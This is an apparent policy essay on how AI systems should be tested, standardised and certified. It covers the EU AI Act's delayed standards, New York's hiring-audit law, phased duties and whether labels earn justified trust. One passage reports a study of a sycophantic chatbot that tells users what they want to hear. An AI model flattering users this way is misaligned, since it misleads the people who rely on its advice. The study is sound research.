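The critics' other argument is that companies will learn to pass a fixed test. This has happened with cars, ITU's example of a product that buyers can compare. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that in 2001 new European cars emitted about 9 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and that by 2015 the gap had grown to about 42 per cent, largely because manufacturers had learned to exploit loopholes in the test. Volkswagen went further and installed software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested for emissions.

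The EU kept using common tests after that, but it introduced a more realistic laboratory test and added emissions tests on real roads. A common method for AI could similarly require new test cases for each round, though these are expensive if experts have to judge every one.

Formal standards also take a long time to develop, so a method that prescribed exact tests for particular technologies would often be out of date before anyone could use it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), which will cover mathematical proof, simulation and statistical evaluation, went back to committee in October 2025 after a vote on its final draft. A second final draft followed in February 2026 and was still a draft in August, when the part on red teaming was also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on systems that answer text prompts with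 text, was still under development in June 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

### A common process with sector-specific tests

The usual compromise is to standardise the process and let each sector define its tests. In medical technology, for example, the standard IEC 60601-1 already sets general safety requirements for electrical medical equipment, and dozens of further standards adapt them to particular devices such as defibrillators. Singapore is moving in this direction with its Starter Kit, which draws on the pilot and on feedback from more than 60 companies. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adapts the kit's process, in which evaluators identify the relevant risks and then decide how much testing those risks require.

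The table shows how the same steps could lead to different tests in two sectors. The limits are illustrative.

| Common step | Ranking job applicants | Summarising colonoscopy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Name the people affected | Applicants, including those no recruiter ever sees | Patients, and doctors who rely on the summary |
| Identify the most serious fault | Suitable applicants from one group drop off the list | The summary leaves out a polyp |
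| Choose a test | Compare selection rates by sex, ethnic origin and both | Compare the extracted facts with a doctor's reading |
| Set a limit | Lowest rate at least four fifths of the highest | No wrong polyp count in 3,000 reports |

An employer choosing between two recruitment tools could compare their results. Results would not be comparable between the two columns, but this hardly matters, because nobody has to choose between a recruitment tool and a medical one.

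A company could still manipulate a common process by leaving awkward risks off its list. Bias was not among the three risks that interested most companies in the pilot, and a provider that doesn't list it won't be tested for it. The common part should therefore include a minimum list of ethical requirements, and a provider that considers one irrelevant should have to explain why in its report. For a tool that rewrites computer code, "The system makes no decisions about people" would be a good reason not to test for discrimination. An auditor could see without running any tests that the same reason would be false for a system that ranks people.

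Companies in a sector have an interest in lenient limits, so regulators and representatives of the people affected should help write the sector's tests. Small sectors may never get their own tests because nobody will pay for them. Language models that people use for everything from recipes to legal advice do not belong to a single sector. The developer of such a model could run the common tests on it, and each company that builds a product on the model could test that product for its own use. That company could reuse the developer's results on resistance to hijacking, for example, but it would have to repeat any test whose outcome its own instructions, data or filters could change.

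## Whether compliance can be required before testing methods are mature

The EU wrote ethical requirements for AI into law in 2024, before any standards body had finished a method for checking them. It has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly for that reason. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had called in July 2025 for a two-year pause.

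The argument for waiting has four steps.

1. An authority can enforce a duty only if it can show that someone has breached it.
2. To show a breach, it needs an agreed test.
3. Without one, assessors reach different verdicts on the same system, and companies cannot know what the law asks of them.
4. Legislators should therefore wait for mature tests before they make the duty binding. (A mature test, roughly, measures the right thing, has known error rates and gives the same verdict in different laboratories.)

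### Does enforcement need an agreed test?

An authority has to show a breach, but a provider can breach the AI Act without its system producing a harmful output. The Act requires providers to define metrics and thresholds in advance and to document their tests. If the provider of the ranking system never set a fairness threshold, an authority can discover this by requesting the documentation. Driouich and colleagues found several systems without a proper threshold, so this check would catch some providers, but it would miss one that set a very lenient threshold and kept perfect records.

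Courts also worked without an agreed test for years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be unlawful if it excludes Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants and is unrelated to the job, even without intent to discriminate. The company had required a high school diploma, which 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men in North Carolina had. Federal agencies did not settle on the four-fifths rule until 1978. Almost any measure would detect a gap as large as the one in *Griggs*, so an agreed test matters mainly for smaller gaps, where the choice of measure can decide the case.

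The claim about differing verdicts has better support. In their first round, the Singapore and Korea institutes got safety results for the same agent that were 22 percentage points apart. An unreliable test also weakens the incentive to comply. If q is the chance that a faulty system fails the test, f the chance that a sound one fails, and L what a failure costs the provider, then repairing a faulty system saves the provider

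(q − f) × L

on average. Suppose that L is €1 million and the repair costs €300,000.

| Test | Faulty systems that fail | Sound systems that fail | Average saving from a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | €800,000 |
| Rough | 60% | 40% | €200,000 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | €0 |

With the rough test, the provider is better off not repairing the fault. A loss of more than €1.5 million would make the repair worthwhile, but a provider whose system has no fault would then lose over €600,000 on average.

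So authorities should not attach heavy penalties to the results of a poor test. This conclusion is narrower than the fourth step, because it does not justify postponing duties to keep logs, inform applicants or run existing tests.

### Europe waits for its standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and the Commission renewed the request in June 2025. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while the drafting committee's timeline, on a Council of the EU page, gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

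CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures the two organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the enquiry, when national members comment and vote, it could skip the formal vote, and the comments would go into the next version. This saves months but gives outsiders less influence on the first version, which companies will build their procedures around. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed the openness of the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

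Meanwhile legislators changed the dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, they moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation cites the late standards and guidance, and also the late appointment of national authorities. It is dated 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July, nine days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. (The research service says that Parliament and Council adopted it on 29 May, but Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from 16 June.)

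The first standard to be published was EN 18286, on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft received 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry vote in January 2026. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, from assigning responsibilities to reporting incidents, but a provider can follow it and still have no agreed way to test for discrimination. In the enquiry draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the clause on verification and validation takes up about one page of 55.

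The table shows the latest known position of the standards most relevant to testing. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended in November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Went to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
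| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Not on the July 2026 list |

The numbering of the draft standards can mislead anyone comparing documents. In February 2026, part 1 of prEN 18229 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité listed a separate part for each of the first three subjects and no general draft on accuracy and robustness. The list names only major projects, so the accuracy and robustness draft may have moved to another number. The research service reported in October that every standard except the one on quality management was still in development.

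EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. The German enquiry on the risk management standard opened in September 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). At the same pace, that standard would be ready less than three months before the rules apply, and a bias standard that entered its enquiry in January 2027 would be ready too late.

Even a finished bias standard may not settle which biases are unacceptable. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* includes in its subject bias that the provider and the organisation using the system do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Suppose an employer asks for a system that prefers applicants without career gaps. Mothers will rank lower because the system works as specified, so on a literal reading the standard might not cover the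 problem, though discrimination law could. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise expect the accuracy standard to leave threshold values to providers. If they are right, companies waiting for the standards to set a pass mark will not get one.

### New York required audits first

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city postponed enforcement twice, until July 2023, to finish its rules. Auditors use a prescribed formula, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, but two auditors with the same data should get the same figures. If the lack of an agreed test were the main obstacle, this law should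 have worked fairly well.

Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance", because an employer largely decides for itself whether its software is covered. The rules apply only if a tool replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision, and an employer whose recruiters read the ranking can argue that the tool does neither. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

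Enforcement was weak too. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

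A better metric would not have solved these problems, because the law relied on complaints from applicants, who can hardly complain about software they have never heard of, and made it easy for employers to stay silent. The law did show that a city can require a measurement before anyone has agreed on a pass mark.

### Auditors before standards

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also sets the deadline for hiring auditors before the deadline for standards. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

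A month without common standards may do little harm, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But each company could set the scope of its audit by contract before the standards exist and then resist changing it. If the standards cover only internal controls, an auditor could confirm that every control is in place without testing how any model behaves.

### What waiting costs

For some products, the European postponement lasts beyond the date the rules start to apply. Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market on that date is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the 2026 regulation, this exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. A provider that sells its first copy of a ranking system in November 2027 can therefore still sell the unchanged version in 2029. Most AI products change often, which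 limits the harm, but the exemption gives providers a reason not to fix a faulty design.

Applicants have some protection in the meantime, because discrimination and data protection law already apply to employers that use software. But evidence is hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer who suspected discrimination after applying twice for the same job without success. It held that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take the employer's refusal to answer into account. In such cases, courts and authorities could examine the logs and documentation that the Act requires, but legislators have postponed those requirements too.

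Some duties can be enforced before testing methods are mature. Most of the checks in Buscemi and colleagues' mapping are controls, which need no mature metric. The duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to decide about them needs no metric. In January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. One objection is that even simple duties need some detail. For logging, the draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires providers to ask whether a possible harm is irreversible and, if so, to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. It is unclear how long that would be for an applicant who never learns why she was rejected. A regulator could set a provisional period, say two years, and change it when the standard is ready.

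Supporters of early rules also argue that rules create demand for testing methods. Few employers would pay for a bias audit that no law or customer required. The European record fits this, since CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures when the original deadline was ten months away, and EN 18286 went from a failed vote to publication in half a year. But EN 18286 was probably one of the easier standards to write, because ISO already had standards for quality management and for managing AI. There is no such model for a pass mark on discrimination, and a deadline cannot make people agree on one.

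A postponement also does not produce any tests by itself. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delays these demands without reducing them.

### What came first in car safety

American car safety law went through a similar dispute. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required safety standards to be stated in objective terms. The first standards applied to cars built from 1968 and required, among other things, seat belts, which an inspector could check for by looking inside the car.

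A later rule required cars to protect people who had not fastened a belt, and the government planned to check this by crashing cars with dummies inside. Carmakers sued, and in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) a federal appeals court held that the government could demand safety technology that did not yet exist. But the court sent the rule back because the dummy's specification was too loose. Two dummies could meet it and still differ in, for instance, how far their necks bent, so the same car might pass with one and fail with the other. The government specified a better dummy in 1973, but political and legal fights delayed the requirement until the late 1980s. From 1979 the government also published results from crash tests at a higher speed than the law required. These tests had no pass mark, but they let buyers compare cars.

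The simple requirement did a great deal of good. Charles Kahane of the American road safety agency estimated in 2015 that car safety technology had saved about 614,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. (Laws that made people wear the belts helped.)

The court's distinction applies well to AI. Legislators may require a fairer system than anyone can yet build, but they should not penalize a provider based on a test whose results depend on who runs it. The comparison is limited because everyone agreed that the chest injuries studied in crash tests were bad, and engineers only had to measure the force. People also disagree about what a fairness test should measure, and a better instrument will not resolve that disagreement.

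### Introducing duties in stages

Legislators can phase in duties according to what each one needs, rather than fully enforcing all of them now or waiting for mature tests. The table applies this approach to the ranking system.

| Duty | What shows a breach | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Inform applicants and keep logs | The notice or the log is missing | A rule on what to record and for how long |
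| Measure selection rates and the effect of swapping names, and publish the results | There are no results, or a rerun on the same data contradicts them | A formula and a clear rule on which systems it covers |
| Explain or correct large gaps | The provider has done neither | A trigger, such as the four-fifths rule |
| Stay within a binding limit | The gap exceeds the limit | A method with known error rates that several laboratories have tried |

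The first duty could apply immediately. The second is roughly New York's law, and it needs a remedy for null compliance. For example, a city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to rank or reject applicants. Failing to declare would then be a breach, and a false declaration would be easier to prove than a wrong opinion about whether the law applies. The binding limit should come last because it is the only duty in the table that depends on a mature test.

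Another design ties the starting date to the standards. The Commission proposed this in November 2025, in the package that ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The rules for listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and Council dropped this trigger and kept 2 December 2027 as a fixed date. A trigger could have brought the rules in sooner, but companies whose employees help write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. The fixed date is easier to plan for, but the bias standard may not be ready by then. In that case, authorities will have to judge each provider's own method, unless the Commission uses its power under the Act to write common specifications.

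Legislators can also refer to the state of the art instead of a fixed test. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules does this in its ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The duty becomes stricter as safeguards improve, and it did not require a harmonised standard first. A second tester can repeat the prompt and look at the result. The approach would work less well for a system that ranks job applicants, because nobody can see discrimination in a single list.

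The regulation also makes it easier to gather the evidence needed to set a limit later. The exception that lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias now extends, on the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems. An employer can therefore check how a ranking system treats ethnic groups among its own applicants, but the new provision does not require it to.

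## What testing does for public trust

Governments and companies often give public trust as a reason to test AI, but more trust is the wrong aim, as the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. Trustworthiness is a property of a system and the people behind it, while trust is the attitude of someone deciding whether to rely on them. O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says auditing bears on trust only because a good audit can reveal who deserves it.

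In a hypothetical example, one in ten systems for ranking job applicants is faulty, and applicants cannot tell which. Seventy per cent of applicants trust a system with a label, and 40 per cent trust one without. One certifier awards its label to systems that pass a test. Ninety per cent of sound systems pass, as do 10 per cent of faulty ones. Another certifier sells its label to any provider, and 90 per cent of providers buy it, whether their systems are sound or faulty.

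| | Label for passing a test | Label for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who trust a sound system | 67% | 67% |
| Applicants who trust a faulty system | 43% | 67% |
| Average over all systems | 65% | 67% |

The label that can be bought produces more trust on average, but all the extra trust is in faulty systems. A researcher who asked people only how much they trusted AI would conclude that this label was better.

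Test results can help people judge correctly whether to trust an AI system only if the provider publishes them. People also have to understand the results and believe whoever reports them, and bad results have to have consequences.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 large developers disclosed about their main models. The table shows how many published test results at release, and how many published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

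| Subject of the tests | Published results | Published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of safeguards | 3 | 0 |

Good capability results attract customers, but Wan and colleagues suggest that risk results could help people who sue the developer. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index overall and xAI scored 14, so developers that withhold information are at least partly choosing to do so.

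The fall in the average score since 2024 is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. Some companies did become more secretive, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025. The models in the index date from 2025 or earlier, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that results on responsible AI benchmarks are rare for the most advanced models.

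Among organisations that use AI, the record may be worse, judging by how few employers in New York published a bias audit.

### Whether people understand the results

O'Neill points out in her essay *Which comes first* that many people will not find published information, will find it obscure, or will not know whether to believe it. Free Systems' *Model Cards* is meant to help by turning developers' technical documents into trading cards that let people compare models and see what safety evidence is missing.

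Short headings on a label can mislead people. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, showed 12 people a Swiss label with four headings. Eleven indicated that "security" covered what they had expected, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users. "Reliability" on this label includes keeping the service running, and some interviewees noticed that the label had no information about the system's accuracy. They feared that the label could lead to blind trust.

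In an experiment reported in *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that participants wanted verification most, yet understood seals for it worse than any others. When Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap*, the labels nudged interviewees' priorities towards sustainability. A provider could exploit this effect by displaying a good energy rating and omitting a bad result on discrimination.

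### What people say would raise their trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and 42 per cent of those asked about AI in human resources were willing to trust it there. But 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust a system if its users had assurance measures in place, such as monitoring its accuracy (84 per cent) and following international standards (83 per cent). Assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74 per cent. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, overall support for such measures rose from 72 to 80 per cent.

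KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the survey, but the university team ran it independently, and the low rank of third-party assurance does not help KPMG. The wording is a bigger problem, because every measure on the list sounds desirable and respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The researchers could have added an empty measure, such as a gold seal with no stated meaning, to find out how many people would agree to anything.

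### What labels do in experiments

Scharowski and colleagues also asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate AI systems in imagined situations, then told them that the systems had earned the Swiss label and asked again. Trust rose from 49 to 58 points out of 100 for high-stakes uses such as hiring, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations. The study had no control group, and participants who rate the same system again right after reading about a label can easily guess what the researchers expect.

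de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Participants imagined applying for a job through a fictional system called MyJob, and in the third experiment some instead imagined a music recommender. The label raised trust in the system's competence by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, 2.1 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The last figure is the best guide, because it comes from 846 people in a sample meant to represent the British population. The first two samples, of 128 and 232 people, came from social media and direct messages.

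Even that figure may exaggerate what the label adds, because the comparison group in the third experiment read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have lowered their trust. The researchers also measured whether people intended to use such systems, but job applicants rarely get to choose whether to use one.

Other experiments found weaker effects on trust. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, seals generally had no effect, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier studies with mixed results, including some in which seals on shopping websites raised trust.

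None of the experiments by Scharowski or de Almeida and their colleagues could show whether people tell a good label from an empty one, because participants never used a real system, sound or faulty. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, some people saw a plain label and others saw one that also listed the seven requirements from the European ethics guidelines. Discouragingly, the list raised trust in the system's competence by another 0.55 points, although it contained no test results.

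In a better experiment, people would work with either a sound or a faulty system, and each system would carry a label it had either earned or bought. Researchers could then measure whether the earned label made people rely more on the sound system and less on the faulty one.

#### Words and behaviour

People may report less trust in an AI system and still follow its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw a label warning them about this tendency or its effects. The warnings lowered participants' moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. This effect is small. If people who saw a warning were paired at random with people who saw none, the warned person would report less trust in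 only about 55 per cent of pairs. The warnings had even less influence on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no significant difference to what people thought of it.

Certificates may work differently from warnings, but the result is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people how they feel. A provider or authority that wants to know whether a label works should measure how many people follow the system's advice or contest its decisions.

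### Whether publishing results changes anything

Publishing test results can protect people who never read them, if it leads providers to fix their systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three companies' programs for classifying sex from photographs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

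This comparison is rough because the first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos. The other companies might have improved their programs anyway. But the improvements were large and came without a law or a certificate. The audit had named the companies and used a measure that anyone could understand.

### Three objections

One objection is that a certificate can make a poor system look trustworthy, as privacy seals have done for some websites. Benjamin Edelman reported in 2011 that sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe checked little before awarding one. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of its annual checks.

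One study cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* found that labels raised trust in less trustworthy AI systems but added nothing above a certain level of trustworthiness. If this holds generally, the least trustworthy systems gain the most trust from a label.

A rival to TRUSTe with stricter requirements did better in Edelman's data, so certifiers should set stricter requirements and withdraw labels more readily. They should also publish which applicants failed and which lost the label, as well as which passed, because people can learn very little from the label of a certifier that has never failed anyone.

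A second objection is that honest disclosure can reduce trust in a provider. Trust should fall if the system is bad. But suppose one provider reports that its system overlooks 20 per cent of suitable applicants, while a competitor whose system overlooks 35 per cent publishes nothing. Applicants may prefer the competitor, and other providers will learn not to publish their results. The best remedy is to require every provider in a sector to publish the same measurements.

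De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled system less if they had also seen a labelled one. Labels could therefore put pressure on providers with something to hide. They could also hurt a small company that has a sound system but cannot afford to certify it.

The third objection is that trust depends more on institutions than on technical reports. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people who considered AI regulation adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67). Yet 83 per cent of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, while 43 per cent considered the rules adequate, so at least a quarter approved of rules they did not know about. The correlation does not show that trust in institutions causes trust in AI, since people who like AI may answer every question favourably. The experiment in which seals worked only for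 people who trusted the issuer is better evidence for the objection.

This objection is largely right about individual readers. Few applicants will study a test report, and those who do must still trust the tester at some point. O'Neill accepts this in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, where she argues that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. But a trade union, a journalist or a rival laboratory can read the report on the applicants' behalf and warn the public about problems. An authority also has to earn the applicants' trust, and it can do so by publishing an embarrassing result and acting on it.

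### A test report for the public

According to You On AI's *Onora O'Neill*, O'Neill's standard for useful transparency is that information should be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. One page cannot meet all four, because a summary that everyone can follow will leave out the details an expert needs to check it. Fischer and colleagues found the same trade-off between simple and complex labels. A provider can deal with this by publishing a short summary that links to the full report, with the test cases, margins of error and raw results.

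The table shows what the summary could contain for a ranking system that failed one of its tests. All the details are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 4.2, for ranking CVs in English for payroll jobs, tested in September 2026 |
| Overall result | Recruiters saw the CVs of 81 out of 100 suitable applicants |
| Worst result | For applicants over 55, they saw 66 out of 100 |
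| Limit | At least 70 in every age group, which the regulator set before the test |
| Not tested | CVs in other languages, and whether applicants can see each other's data |
| Tester | A laboratory that the regulator chose and paid |
| Consequence | Recruiters read every CV themselves until the system passes a new test |
| Applicant's rights | Anyone rejected since June can have a person reread their CV, free of charge |

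The summary gives numbers of people because these are easier to picture than a fairness index. It also avoids a single overall score, which would give the provider one number to game. O'Neill warns in a Times Higher Education interview, *Onora O’Neill*, that metrics have created perverse incentives in universities.

The last row may do more for trust than the others. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back unwanted goods without asking questions, which shows customers it is confident in its products. An employer that promises to reread rejected CVs takes a similar risk, because the promise becomes expensive if the system makes many mistakes.

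The publisher should also test the summary before using it. It could show the summary for a sound system to one group of applicants and the summary for a faulty system to another, then ask both groups whether they would request a second reading of their CV. If the two groups answered alike, the summary would need rewriting, even if everyone found it clear and reassuring.
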